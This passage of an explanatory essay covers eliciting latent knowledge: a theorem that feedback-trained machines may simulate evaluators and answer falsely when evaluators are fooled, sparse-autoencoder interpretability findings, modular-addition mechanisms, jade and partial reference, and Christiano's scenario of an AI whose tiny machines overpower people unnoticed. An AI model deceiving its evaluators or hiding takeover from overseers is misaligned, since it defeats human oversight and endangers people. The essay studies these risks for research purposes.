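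They also limited the problem to cases in which the machine understands the question but gives an unambiguously wrong answer. They thought being able to predict people's answers to almost any hypothetical question about what the words mean would be enough for understanding. A very good imitator of people would meet this condition. It could predict that Ben would say "she hasn't paid me" if he knew about the tampering, so its wrong answer wouldn't come from ignorance of the word "paid". The difficulty is getting training to select a rule that *uses* this knowledge.

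### What perfect feedback can't guarantee

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) added a theorem to this dispute in June 2026 with *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They represented the world, the machine's beliefs and the developers' feedback as diagrams of causes and effects. They called an answer *truthful* if it is correct, and *honest* if it gives the most probable value under the machine's own model. An evaluator, which may be a person or another system, rewards answers that match its own best guess. A machine is *robustly capable* if it earns the highest possible expected reward in every situation under consideration.

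Their simpler result concerns evaluators whose mistakes a machine can learn to predict. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 training questions involve a faked transfer and the evaluator believes every fake. A truthful machine would score 950 points, but one that predicted the evaluator's opinion would score all 1,000. Friedl and colleagues proved that in such cases every robustly capable machine gives the evaluator's answers instead of honest ones. The proof assumes that the machine's answers affect only its reward and that the best way of answering depends on the circumstances. If the evaluator's 50 errors were unpredictable, the machine would still do best by answering honestly.

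The main theorem supposes that the evaluator makes no mistakes at all during training. It has three further conditions:

- The reward depends on agreement with the evaluator's best guess.
- The evaluator would make mistakes in some situation outside training.
- The training method is *indifferent* between robustly capable machines, which means that, for all the developers know, it could produce any of them.

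Under these conditions, training may produce a machine that simulates the evaluator rather than one that answers honestly. In the proof, the machine's goal could be to say what is true or to say what the evaluator believes, and the same answers serve both goals throughout training. A machine with the second goal therefore passes every test and starts giving false answers only when it meets a situation that fools the evaluator.

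The theorem depends mainly on the condition of indifference. If a method could produce any machine that does well in training, and one of those machines is a simulator, then the method could produce a simulator. The theorem gives no probability for this, and it doesn't apply to a method that reliably favours honest machines. A penalty on computing time might produce such a method, if it worked. Friedl and colleagues also suggest basing feedback on what researchers find inside the network. The theorem does show that good answers alone can't guarantee an honest machine, however carefully people check them.

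### If the machine has no variable for payment

Friedl and colleagues assume that the machine's model has the same variables as the real environment, and that each question refers to one of them. They say this sets ontology mismatch aside. The theorem doesn't cover a machine with no variable for payment, and their definition of honesty doesn't apply to it directly.

The map c suggests a repair, but the machine has to translate its states with c before it picks the most probable answer. Suppose it gives probability 0.3 to a payment in coins, 0.3 to a payment by phone, and 0.4 to the evening when Ben only held the coins while Ana tied her shoe. If the machine picked the most probable state and then translated it, it would answer "no", because Ana didn't pay in that state. If it translated all the states first and then added up the probabilities, it would get 0.6 for payment and answer "yes".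 The second answer is the honest one, because the question is about payment and not about any particular realizer.

With this repair, the impossibility argument still seems to hold, since it needs only two ways of answering that agree in training and differ elsewhere. Besides the correct map and the imitation of the evaluator, mismatched variables allow many maps that handle the labelled realizers correctly but get some unseen ones wrong. For example, a machine might faithfully report its beliefs through a map that leaves out payments made by tapping a phone. It would be mistaken about what people mean by "payment", but methods that detect imitation or deception might not catch the error, because the machine wouldn't be imitating anybody or hiding anything.

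A more encouraging result in the paper may not hold without shared variables. Friedl and colleagues proved that, given enough information, a sufficiently capable machine is honest exactly when it is truthful. Their proof uses an earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt that a machine that performs well enough across many situations must have learned a nearly correct causal model. If the variables are shared, a correct model includes the correct value for payment, but otherwise the machine could predict every coin and ledger entry perfectly and still translate them wrongly.

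### Could a few safe answers lead to all the others?

After the 2021 report, some alignment researchers proposed a more general argument against learning the translation from narrow data, and a long online debate followed. The researchers defined an *automated ontology identifier* as a procedure that takes a predictor and correct labels for a limited set of easy cases, and produces a reporter guaranteed never to output "yes" when the true answer is "no" and to output "yes" in at least one case outside the easy set. The procedure may assume that a simple function could give such answers from something the predictor has already computed.

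Suppose such a procedure exists, and the easy set contains only payments in coins. The reporter might correctly output "yes" for some payments in banknotes. The developers can add these to the labelled cases, train a new predictor and reporter, and correctly identify a few payments by cheque. Since no reporter outputs a wrong "yes", the reporters together don't either. If suitable predictors can always be found, the process can stop only when it has covered every case, so a few labels about coins would determine what counts as a payment in all of them.

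The proposers concluded that no such procedure is likely to exist, though they admitted they had no formal proof. They argued that extending a concept to unfamiliar cases depends on what people care about. In one of their examples, surgery turns a pet dog into its mirror image, down to the molecules. Its organs look healthy, but it can't digest any food on Earth, so it starves. A diamond turned into its mirror image would be as good as before. Labels for ordinary dogs and diamonds contain nothing about this difference.

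Critics objected to the intermediate steps, because steady progress need not reach every case. A reporter could learn to recognise payments of up to eleven coins, then twelve, then thirteen, improving in every round without ever recognising payment by cheque. The requirement that a reporter never give a false "yes" is also very hard to meet. If each round had an independent 1% chance of introducing an error, the chance of completing 100 rounds without one would be about 37%, and each error would become a label for later rounds. The proposers suggested combining reporters that use different sensors, but a critic pointed out that many reporters can share the same blind spot.

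The most basic objection was that a machine can't get new evidence by labelling its own guesses. Suppose two possible meanings of "payment" agree about coins and disagree about phone taps. Labels for coins fit both, so a reporter that must never wrongly say "yes" can't say it about phone taps. The proposers replied that machines learn to tell cats from dogs very well, although the same reasoning would seem to show that they can't, because any set of labelled photographs also fits some other distinction.

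Both sides have a point, because the objection concerns guarantees and the reply concerns what usually happens. Labelled photographs don't prove that the developers meant cats, but a network usually learns the right category because, among all the rules that fit the labels, training tends to produce one that people would also find natural. The same could happen with payment, and a few thousand labels might then be plenty. But the labels would not have ruled out the other rules, and a perfect score on them would not show whether training had produced the right one.

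## Do present neural networks hold human concepts in one piece?

Researchers can look inside existing neural networks for counterparts to human concepts. Payment would have a single counterpart in a network if one internal unit were active for every payment and nothing else, and the network used that unit to make predictions. Individual neurons rarely work this way, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Many researchers therefore use a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that rewrites the first network's activity in terms of more specific units.

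The activity at one place in a language model is a list of numbers. GPT-2 Small, an early model from OpenAI, has 768 of them for each word or piece of a word. A sparse autoencoder approximates this list, x, by a sum:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

Here b is a constant, each d is a direction in the space of possible activity, and each f is a non-negative number that measures how strongly its direction is present. A direction together with its f is called a *latent* (a narrower use of the word than Wentworth and Lorell's), and the latents together form a dictionary. Dictionaries are usually much larger than the list they describe, but only a few latents are active at once. One dictionary in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) has 49,152 latents, of which about 42 are active on an average word. Training minimizes the error in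 rebuilding x plus a penalty for active latents, and human concepts appear in neither term. Researchers name the latents afterwards, mostly by reading the passages that activate them.

### Splitting and absorption

A small dictionary might have one latent for punctuation marks, while a larger one has separate latents for commas, full stops and question marks and none for punctuation in general. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Martin-Linares and Ling, 2026) gives this as an example of *splitting*. In the larger dictionary, punctuation corresponds to a disjunction of latents (comma, full stop or question mark).

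In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) described a problem that is harder to notice, which they call absorption. The word "short" begins with S, so if a dictionary has one latent for "starts with S" and another for "short", both should be active on that word. But two active latents incur a larger penalty than one. Training can avoid the extra penalty by adding the S direction to the "short" latent and leaving the general latent off, which rebuilds the activity equally well. The general latent is then no longer active on every word that starts with S.

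They first produced it in artificial data with four known features, each with its own direction. One feature was present in 25% of cases and another in 5%. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. When the rarer feature occurred only together with the more common one, the latent for the more common feature stayed off whenever both were present, so it missed a fifth of the cases it should have covered.

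The same thing happened in Gemma 2 2B, a Google language model, when Chanin and colleagues asked it for the first letters of words. One latent seemed to stand for "starts with S". It scored 0.81 on a measure that reaches 1 only if a latent is active on all the right words and no others. The model could name the first letter of "short", but this latent was off for that word and a latent for "short" itself was on. The "short" latent's direction overlapped with the S direction about a fifth as much as the first latent's did, but it was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount of S. Switching off the "short" latent affected the model's answer far more than switching off any other latent, but made little difference once the researchers had removed its S component.

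Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model dictionary they tested, including hundreds that other researchers had released. It was more common in larger dictionaries and in those with fewer latents active at once. A developer who relied on a "payment" latent could see it respond correctly to coins, cheques and cards for months before discovering that it had never responded to contactless phone payments.

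This gap may be in the dictionary rather than the network. Chanin and colleagues also trained a *linear probe*, which takes a weighted sum of the network's activity and applies a cut-off, on words with labelled first letters. The probe was more accurate than any dictionary's latents, and it correctly classified "short". So the first letter was available in a simple form in the network's activity, even though no single latent in the dictionary tracked it.

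### Are latents basic units?

Leask and colleagues asked whether a large enough dictionary would reveal a network's basic units, which would have to be unique, complete and impossible to break down further. To test completeness, they trained eight dictionaries, with between 768 and 98,304 latents, on the same layer of GPT-2 Small and moved latents from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. A latent that improved the reconstruction of the layer's activity carried information the smaller dictionary lacked, while one that worsened it repeated information the dictionary already had.

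Enlarging a dictionary divides old categories more finely and also adds new ones. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no close match in the smallest, including one for the phrase "make sure".

A sparse autoencoder can also combine concepts into a single latent. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary can use six latents, one for each colour and each shape, so a blue square activates two. A larger dictionary can use nine, one for each combination, so a blue square activates only one. The sparsity penalty favours the nine latents, although they contain no extra information.

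To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the directions of 49,152 latents. It represented each direction using about four of its own 2,304 units. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into units for science, famous people, German things, astronomy, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. These breakdowns accounted for about 55% of the variation in the directions. GPT-4o mini, another language model, matched a breakdown to the correct latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Leask and colleagues remain unsure whether basic units exist.

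### When do two latents stand for the same thing?

If two dictionaries divide the same network differently, we need a way to match their latents. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov et al., November 2026) compares three measures. One compares the latents' directions, another compares when they are active, and the third compares how the network's output changes when each is removed. All three give 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no relation, but one measure can give 1 to a pair that another gives 0. Suppose a punctuation latent splits into a comma latent and a question mark latent, and both keep its direction. The two new latents score 1 for direction but 0 for activity, because no mark is both a comma and a question mark.

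Suvorikova and colleagues also calculated how similar each piece should be to the original latent in an idealized split. If a piece takes over a share m of the original's energy (its average squared activity), the similarity between the piece's activity and the original's is √m. A comma latent with 64% of the energy would score 0.8, and a question-mark latent with 4% would score 0.2. A rare realizer could therefore look almost unrelated to the general concept even when it is entirely a case of that concept.

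These measures work poorly for functional concepts. Suppose one latent is active for coins and another for phone taps, their directions are perpendicular, and each makes the network predict that Ben will drop his claim. They share the effect that matters but score 0 on all three measures. Even the comparison of outputs gives 0, because it tests both latents on the same input, and removing a latent that is off changes nothing. To detect multiple realization, researchers would have to compare the coin latent's effect when somebody pays in coins with the phone latent's effect when somebody taps a phone.

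Matches are also often partial. Suvorikova and colleagues trained autoencoders on a very small language model for children's stories, using the same data but different random starting points. Two latents from different runs were both most active on "mom", "dad" and "my". The matching assigned 98.75% of the first latent's energy to the second, but this made up only 54.76% of the second's energy, so the second latent covered most of what the first did and much else.

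### A set of latents for each concept

A concept may correspond to a set of latents that are active together. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak tested this in *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) with words from classic psychology experiments, in which people sorted things into categories such as birds and judged how typical each one was. They counted two words as similar if both activated many of the same latents.

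In the main tests, on a small Google model called Gemma 3 270M, these sets recovered the human categories no better than the network's raw activity did. They also didn't reflect people's judgments of typicality, such as that a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin. The correlation with people's typicality rankings was around zero for most categories.

Bolik and colleagues then added adjectives to nouns. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so the latents for "shovel" should stay active when "yellow" comes before it, and some latents for "yellow" should join them. In artificial data, the sets of active latents behaved much like this when the dictionary was large enough. But in a real language model, across 200 series of phrases with up to five adjectives, they report a substantial mismatch between how much the set of active latents changed and how much people would say the concept had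 changed.

This result makes it risky to define a concept by a fixed list of latents, even for an ordinary object. It doesn't show that the network failed to represent the shovel, because a language model has to predict the next word, and different words may follow "yellow shovel" than "shovel".

A geometric result explains why some concepts need several latents. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation in Sparse Autoencoders*, treat a concept as a set of inputs, each of which is a point in the space of the network's activity. In the simplest kind of autoencoder, a latent is active on one side of a flat boundary. Let C be the concept's points and D all the others. With finitely many points, the conditions are:

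- One latent can separate C from D if and only if the convex hulls of C and D don't overlap. (A convex hull is the smallest region that contains a set of points and every straight line between them.)
- Several latents that must *all* be active can separate C from D if and only if no point of D lies in the convex hull of C.

In the example of metal and non-metal money, no single latent can pick out money, because no weighted sum with one cut-off separates money from everything else. If we plot "metal" against "first kind of country", the two combinations that count as money are at opposite corners of a square. But two latents can each cut off one of the other corners, leaving a strip that contains only money.

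Zhang and colleagues conclude that splitting a concept across several latents does not always work. Suppose coin payments lie at one end of a line, phone payments at the other, and the evening when Ben only held the coins in the middle. Any latent that is active at both ends is also active in the middle, so requiring several such latents to be active together cannot exclude that evening. We could still capture the concept with "or", by using one group of latents for coins or another for phones, but "or" can also capture a rigged set.

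These conditions concern what suitable latents could do, but training may not produce such latents. Zhang and colleagues also point out that concepts and latents match many-to-many. A latent that is active for tigers and cars may pick out a good category for the network, even though the grouping seems muddled to us.

### Do the pieces belong to the network or to the tool?

Much of the evidence suggests that the autoencoder breaks up concepts the network may hold in one piece. In Chanin and colleagues' artificial data, the general feature had one direction by construction, but the autoencoder still produced a latent that failed to activate in some cases where the feature was present. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, reports a 2024 experiment in which one dictionary assigned 593 latents to a direction that had almost no effect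 on the network's output. A dictionary trained to preserve the network's behaviour assigned two latents to the same direction. The survey also notes that a network may represent a quantity, such as the number of characters in a line, along a curve. An autoencoder built from straight directions needs several latents to approximate that curve, though the network may treat it as one thing.

Researchers can also change the pieces without changing the network. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) arranged latents in a tree, where a specific latent can be active only if the general latent above it is also active. This prevents absorption between them. The resulting dictionaries matched or improved on earlier designs on standard measures of splitting and absorption.

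But a tree can contain false relationships. In one of these dictionaries, a latent for words such as "today" and "morning" was weakly active whenever a latent for "Republican" and "Democrat" was active. A test based only on which latents are active together would classify party politics as a special case of time. Cao and colleagues therefore also require the general latent's direction to help rebuild the specific concept.

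We may learn little about a network from a dictionary, even if its latents are easy to describe. Shi and colleagues cite a comparison in which a language model used short descriptions of latents to predict when they would be active. Trained dictionaries scored 0.90, and dictionaries whose directions were kept at their random starting values scored 0.87.

Some structure does seem to belong to the network. Martin-Linares and Ling trained a series of autoencoders on one layer of Gemma 2 2B, and after each round kept the latents that contributed most to predicting the next word. Of these latents, 197 were kept in both of the last two of seven rounds. But each round began with the directions kept from the previous one, which weakens this evidence. According to Shi and colleagues, some studies find that separate runs produce different directions within the same stable region of activity.

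Interventions provide better evidence. Shi and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment in which researchers isolated a small component of the activity associated with a concept, typically 6 or 7% of its variance, and swapped it for the matching component of another concept. The second concept then appeared among the network's top five outputs in 59% of trials. Swapping everything else produced this result in only 5%. The network clearly used the small component, although that component combined several directions.

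A split in a dictionary does not establish multiple realization in a network. For that, researchers would have to show that the network itself handles coins and phones through different states, and that no simple shared feature, such as one a linear probe could read, covers both.

### Clocks and pizzas

Another way to look for multiple realization is to train several networks on the same task and compare how they do it. A popular task is modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock, so three hours after ten is one o'clock. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks to add numbers that wrap around at 59. There are 59 × 59 = 3,481 possible questions, and each answer is correct for 59 of them. "The sum is 6" is therefore a disjunction of 59 cases that a short rule covers, like the odd number of switches.

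Their networks placed the numbers around a circle, and from there Zhong and colleagues distinguished two procedures. The *clock* adds the two angles, which requires multiplying coordinates:

cos(u + v) = cos u × cos v − sin u × sin v

The *pizza* procedure takes the point midway between the two numbers and checks which slice of the circle it falls in. On an ordinary clock face, 1 and 5 add up to 6, as do 2 and 4, and the midpoint of each pair lies towards 3. The numbers 7 and 11 also add up to 6 after wrapping around, but their midpoint lies towards 9, directly opposite 3. Each answer therefore corresponds to a pair of opposite slices. The procedure fails for numbers directly opposite each other, such as 12 and 6, because their midpoint is the centre, which doesn't fall in any one slice.

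On a circle of 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but some pairs come close. The networks compensated for these pairs by using several circles, each with the numbers in a different order, so a pair nearly opposite on one circle might be close together on another. In one pizza network, 32.8% of answers were correct using the main circle alone, and 91.4% were correct using three circles.

The procedures also leave different traces. If w is the angle between neighbouring numbers, the support that each gives to a candidate answer c is:

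- Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))
- Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

In a pizza network, confidence in the right answer should depend on how far apart a and b are. When the researchers isolated a single circle in one network, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in its outputs, compared with about 75% for the clock formula. Another test measured whether small changes to the first number affect the output in the same way as small changes to the second. They should in a pizza network but not in a clock network. The pizza network scored 99.37% for symmetry and the clock network 33.36%. The two networks differed mainly in *attention*, the mechanism that combines information from different positions in the input, which was fixed in the pizza network and learned in the clock network.

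McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argued in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that the two networks' procedures are versions of one abstract algorithm. The networks had looked like a textbook case of multiple realization, computing the same function by different means. The algorithm resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem, an old result about recovering a number from its remainders. For example, several numbers below 91 leave remainder 3 when divided by 7, and several leave remainder 10 when divided by 13, but only 10 does both.

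Because 59 is prime, addition that wraps around at 59 can't be split into smaller problems like this. But a neuron can be active for a range of answers that lie near one another on its circle. Neurons that use another circle respond to a different range, and after a few circles only one answer has strong support. If each circle halved the candidates, six would be enough for 59 numbers, since 2⁶ = 64. McCracken and colleagues proved that, under simplifying assumptions, the number of different circles needed grows only with the logarithm of the number at which the sums wrap around. They compare clock and pizza networks to two programs that search a network of links in the same order but store their lists differently.

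This description is abstract, but it makes predictions that could have failed, so the networks don't look alike merely because it is vague. As predicted, the number of circles grew roughly logarithmically in clock networks, pizza networks and simpler networks without attention. When sums wrapped around at 66, which is not prime, all the types of network tended to use circles that divide 66 exactly, as in the original theorem.

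Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) argued in a follow-up, *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, that the two procedures are even closer than that. In the networks that Zhong and colleagues had released, they studied all the neurons for one circle as a group. Early in both networks, the neurons' activity formed the same flat disc, the shape expected of the pizza procedure, and two dimensions captured over 99% of its variation. They concluded that the clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally in training. In a network that received the two numbers side by side, without adding them first, the activity formed a doughnut-shaped surface instead. Zhong and colleagues' symmetry scores still differ between the clock and pizza networks, so whether they count as using one procedure or two depends on which properties matter.

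### Comparing procedures without naming them

Méloux and colleagues showed that many algorithms can fit the same small network, so it is risky to describe each network's algorithm first and then compare the descriptions. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, skip the descriptions. They make a variant of each network by altering parts that don't matter for the task. They then ask whether each network's internal activity is closer to its own variant's than to the other network's, where two patterns of activity are close if a linear transformation can turn one into the other. If the networks work in the same way, the answer should be "yes" about half the time. With s yeses in n rounds of two questions, the score is:

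congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|

Ten yeses in ten rounds give 1, and twenty give 0.

To check the method, Sun and Toneva hand-built networks that decide whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. The networks used six procedures, four that sort the list and two that count its members. Each procedure had 100 variants, and all 600 networks were at least 96% accurate. Pairs of networks with the same procedure scored high. The sorting procedures averaged 0.43 when compared with each other and 0.01 when compared with the counting procedures.

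Sun and Toneva also tested trained language models on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to". Earlier work had found that GPT-2 models complete these sentences using one internal mechanism and Pythia models using another. Average congruity within the two families was 0.73 and 0.92, and between them it was 0.13. Two Pythia models resembled GPT-2 models more than expected, and the researchers could only guess why. Using the method also requires knowing which parts of a network don't matter, which is hard to determine in a large model.

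### Are the realizers as different as Kim assumed?

Kim's argument works only if the realizers of a concept are so different that studying some of them gives no evidence about the rest. The clock and pizza formulas for modular addition differ, but networks that use one still give evidence about networks that use the other. Someone who had counted circles only in pizza networks could have correctly predicted that the number in clock networks would also grow slowly. The task alone doesn't guarantee this slow growth. Simple one-layer networks that receive each number as a separate switch use every available circle, which means 29 circles for 59 numbers, while networks that learn their own representation of the numbers use only a handful.

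This is roughly what Block would have expected, because the clock and pizza networks had the same task, a similar structure and the same kind of training. It doesn't refute Kim, because sorting and counting are different procedures, and the mechanisms in GPT-2 and Pythia seem to differ too. But researchers can now test Kim's premise for a particular group of realizers, and the answer can depend on the level of description.

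The addition example also differs from the payment example, because clock and pizza are two networks that realize addition, while Ana's payments are different states of one model that realize payment. Similar procedures in separate networks don't show that one network treats coins and ledger entries alike.

### What the results can't show about a more capable system

None of these studies tested a functional concept that can be realized in an open-ended range of ways. The first letter of a word is a fact about spelling, and the questions in modular addition can all be listed, with known answers. A closer test would train a probe on payments by coin and cheque and try it on payments made by tapping a phone and on the evening when Ana tied her shoe. It would then change the state the probe found and check whether the network's forecasts about Ben changed.

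Language models are also a favourable case for finding human concepts. They learn from text in which people constantly use words such as "payment", and the category helps them predict the next word. A machine that learns from camera footage and bank records is less likely to form the category, but it might still do so if it forecasts human behaviour, because people who have been paid behave differently from people who haven't.

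Most of the networks here are tiny by present standards, and larger ones might split human concepts either more or less. Larger dictionaries split concepts more finely, but Leask and colleagues enlarged only the dictionary, so their result doesn't show that larger networks do the same. Dictionaries also miss some of a network's activity. Shi and colleagues report that dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet, a much larger model from Anthropic, explained at least 65% of the variation in one layer's activity, leaving up to 35% unexplained. If a more capable system had categories that people have no words for, researchers might find them in the unexplained part, or they might find latents for them but be unable to say what the latents have in common.

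## What should the machine say when a case divides the concept?

Even a perfect translation map could not classify some events correctly, because people haven't settled whether the concept covers them. Missing a realizer in the training examples is a different problem. Tapping a phone at a checkout counts as payment by standards people already had, even if nobody labelled an example. In the unsettled cases, those standards support both answers, so no label would be correct.

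### When jadeite came to China

Putnam, like Kim, used jade as an example of a word for two minerals. He thought the Chinese word had covered both from the start. Joseph LaPorte gives a different history in *Natural Kinds and Conceptual Change* (2004). According to Neil Levy's review of the book (2004), LaPorte held that the word applied only to nephrite for thousands of years. Chinese craftsmen knew nephrite so well that when they came across jadeite, they saw at once that it was a different mineral. After a period of debate, they extended the word to it anyway.

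Many philosophers think that a word like "water" applies to whatever shares the inner make-up of the original samples. On that view, the craftsmen should have refused to call jadeite jade. LaPorte concluded that earlier use had left the matter open, so the craftsmen would have been right either way. He argues that inquiry often turns up several plausible candidates for what a term refers to, and that scientists then refine the term's meaning instead of discovering what it had meant all along. For example, people once called only yellow stones "topaz", then extended the word to blue stones with basically the same structure. But they kept "ruby" for red stones, even though stones of other colours have the same structure. The facts still rule out some choices. People could have decided either way about whether whales are fish, but they couldn't correctly have decided that whales are rodents.

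The evidence about jade is mixed. Hughes, Leelawatanasuk and colleagues (2012), in *Guangzhou Jade Market Puzzle*, report that the new stone, jadeite, came from Upper Burma in quantity during the Qing dynasty. The Chinese understood that it was different and named the vivid green variety *feicui*, after the feathers of the kingfisher. This fits an objection from Levy, who suggested that if Chinese speakers still distinguish the two stones, calling both "jade" may mean no more than calling koalas "bears". But Hughes and colleagues also say that the Chinese traditionally defined jade by its "virtues", such as toughness, a fine texture and the ability to take a high polish. If that was the standard, jadeite already met it, and nobody had to decide whether to count it as jade.

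In 2007 the philosopher Ian Hacking traced the history of the European word "jade", which fits neither Putnam's story nor LaPorte's. In the sixteenth century, Spaniards in the Americas found people using jadeite against pains in the side and named the stone *piedra de ijade*, "stone of the flank". According to the American Museum of Natural History's *"Jade" By Any Other Name*, Europeans later forgot the stone but kept the name, and gave it to nephrite carvings from China. The word "nephrite" itself comes from the Latin name for the American stone. In 1863 the French chemist Augustin Damour found that some of the Chinese pieces were chemically different, and he named their mineral jadeite. So if the original samples fixed the meaning of the European word, Europeans had been wrong to call nephrite jade. The museum calls the name a "total misnomer", but people went on using it.

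The trade's name "jadeite" has since turned out to cover more than one mineral too. *From Fei Cui to Jadeite and Back*, by the gem laboratory Lotus Gemology, explains that the stone sold under that name is a rock made up of three minerals, in grains too small for normal laboratory instruments to tell apart easily. In July 2023 the laboratory stopped using "jadeite" on its reports and went back to "fei cui", which covers all three.

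Suppose a Qing merchant had asked a machine whether his green Burmese stone was jade. If LaPorte is right, even data on the position of every atom in the stone would have given the machine no reason to answer "yes" rather than "no".

### Truth on every candidate

In *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973), the philosopher Hartry Field argued that there is sometimes no fact about which of two things a term refers to, and that we should then say it *partially refers* to both. His example was "mass" as physicists used it before Einstein. Relativity distinguishes two quantities that Newton's physics had treated as one. Rest mass is the same at every speed, while relativistic mass grows with speed and is about twice the rest mass at 87% of the speed of light. Nothing earlier physicists said or did determined which of the two "mass" referred to.

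Field's approach gives a rule for sentences:

- A sentence is true if it is true on every candidate for what the term refers to.
- It is false if it is false on every candidate.
- Otherwise it is neither true nor false.

"The Earth has more mass than the Moon" is true whether "mass" means rest mass or relativistic mass, so a Newtonian who said it spoke the truth. "A particle keeps the same mass when it speeds up" is true of rest mass but false of relativistic mass, so it is neither true nor false.

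The concept of payment can divide in the same way. Suppose Ben sells Ana a bicycle lamp for twenty euros and lets her take it home before she pays. She later sends him digital tokens worth twenty euros, and he receives them and accepts them as the price of the lamp. But a recent law says that such tokens can't discharge a debt, so a court would still uphold a claim against Ana for twenty euros.

"Payment" now has two candidates. Payment in practice is a transfer that the seller accepts as settling what he is owed, and payment in law is a transfer that legally ends the debt. If Ana had handed over coins, she would have paid on both candidates. She paid on neither when Ben held her coins while she tied her shoe. Her transfer of tokens is a payment in practice but not in law, so by Field's rule "Ana paid Ben" is neither true nor false. The rough definition of payment as moving money "to discharge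 a debt" doesn't decide between the candidates, because the phrase can describe either Ana's purpose or the result.

The machine can still answer many questions about the tokens definitely. "Ana sent Ben something worth twenty euros" doesn't use the divided word. "Ana paid Ben, and he can no longer take her to court" is false on both candidates, because he can still take her to court. If she also made two ordinary payments that week, "she made more than one payment" is true on both, although there is no single correct count. One odd result of the rule is that "Either Ana paid Ben or she didn't" is true on every candidate, though neither half of it is.

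A divided concept requires a separate translation map for each candidate meaning, and the machine can answer a plain "yes" or "no" only when the maps agree. Probabilities also depend on which meaning is used. Suppose the machine gives a probability of 0.6 that Ana paid in coins, 0.3 that she sent tokens, and 0.1 that she did nothing. The probability that she paid is then 0.9 in practice, where tokens count as payment, and 0.6 in law, where only coins do. Averaging these to 0.75 would combine uncertainty about what happened with ambiguity in the word "paid", and better evidence could resolve only the uncertainty.

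### Five possible replies

Somebody asks, "Did Ana pay Ben?", and the machine is certain that she sent tokens.

| Reply | Is it true? | How useful is it? |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes." | Only on the practical candidate | Enough for a friend who wonders whether Ben is still annoyed, but it misleads somebody who wants to know if he could sue |
| "No." | Only on the legal candidate | Warns a lawyer, but suggests to most people that Ben got nothing |
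| "Neither. The word doesn't settle it." | Yes, if Field's rule is right | Conveys almost nothing about what happened |
| "He accepted tokens from her, but legally she still owes him the money." | Yes, on both candidates | Covers what most people would want to know |
| "Do you mean whether he accepted it, or whether the debt is legally over?" | A question is neither true nor false | Good when a full report would be long, but it takes time, and the person may not have thought about the difference |

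Reporting the split seems the best reply here. It avoids the word "paid", so it would stay true even if people later decided that such tokens count as payment. It is also short, because there are only two candidates and both can be described in ordinary words. With a dozen candidates, a clarifying question would be better.

The context can also make clear which candidate is meant. If Ben's lawyer asks while drafting a claim, "paid" almost certainly means legally paid, so "no" is a true answer. Explaining the ambiguity in reply to every such question would be tiresome and no more truthful.

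If enough people relied on the same machine, a simple "yes" to everybody might also settle the word's meaning by habit. LaPorte expects vague terms to become more precise over time, but a reviewer of his book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews doubts that they tend to, or that it would be good if they did. Experts persuaded the public that whales aren't fish, yet they left the public's use of "jade" alone. Whether tokens should count as payment affects buyers, sellers and courts, so they have a better claim to decide it than a machine does. Developers could easily make the decision for them by accident. If the people who label examples can choose only "paid" or "not paid", they will have to classify tokens one way or the other before anyone has really decided the question.

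### True answers that leave out what matters

An answer can be true on every candidate and still be bad, because realizers with the same role can have different consequences. Coins and a card payment can both pay for the lamp, but the buyer's bank can sometimes take a card payment back weeks later. If this happens to one card payment in fifty, Ben's expected loss on a twenty-euro lamp is 40 cents, and he may not care. On a 20,000-euro car it is 400 euros, and he would certainly want to know before he handed over the keys, even though "Yes, she paid you" is as true of the car as of the lamp.

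Christiano noticed a similar problem with illness. Suppose Alice has a few unusual bacteria in her lungs that won't make her ill. The map c would have to label her "sick" or "not sick", though a better answer would mention the bacteria. He didn't think safety required the better answer, but the problem made him wonder whether learning c was the right aim.

In his more worrying example, an AI's plan includes building tiny machines that human concepts can't represent, and the map c discards them just as it discards bacteria. The machines could easily overpower everyone, and computers built out of them are steering the future, but in human terms people still appear to be in control. If people ask "Are we in control?", the translated answer may be "yes". They might also ask whether they are free to think things through, and get a wrong answer because the machines are manipulating them.

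Christiano at first expected this to be a severe problem, but later came to think it was probably manageable. His central reason was that events we can't understand are a problem only if they have consequences we do understand. He filled this out in several steps:

- People don't have to understand everything now. If they stay safe, keep their options open and can deliberate well, they will eventually learn about the tiny machines and can then decide what to do.
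- To spoil that deliberation, the tiny machines must have effects that human concepts can express. Suppose they slightly bias events in people's brains that seem random, so that people end up choosing to make more paperclips. An AI that understood the bias could report that these events favour paperclips without explaining how.
- The AI might not look far enough ahead to see the harm. But if it is causing the trouble, or could prevent it, it must be reasoning in some way about long-term effects, and people can ask about that reasoning.
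- Computers made of tiny machines might do the reasoning instead. The AI must then either simulate them or understand why they produce such effects, and in both cases it has knowledge to translate.

Ben is in a similar position on a small scale. He can understand "her bank could take this money back in March" without knowing how card networks work. In their later work on the diamond in the vault, Christiano and colleagues pointed out that people needn't understand how someone has tampered with a camera. If they ask whether the video shows what is really happening and the answer is "no", they can reject the plan.

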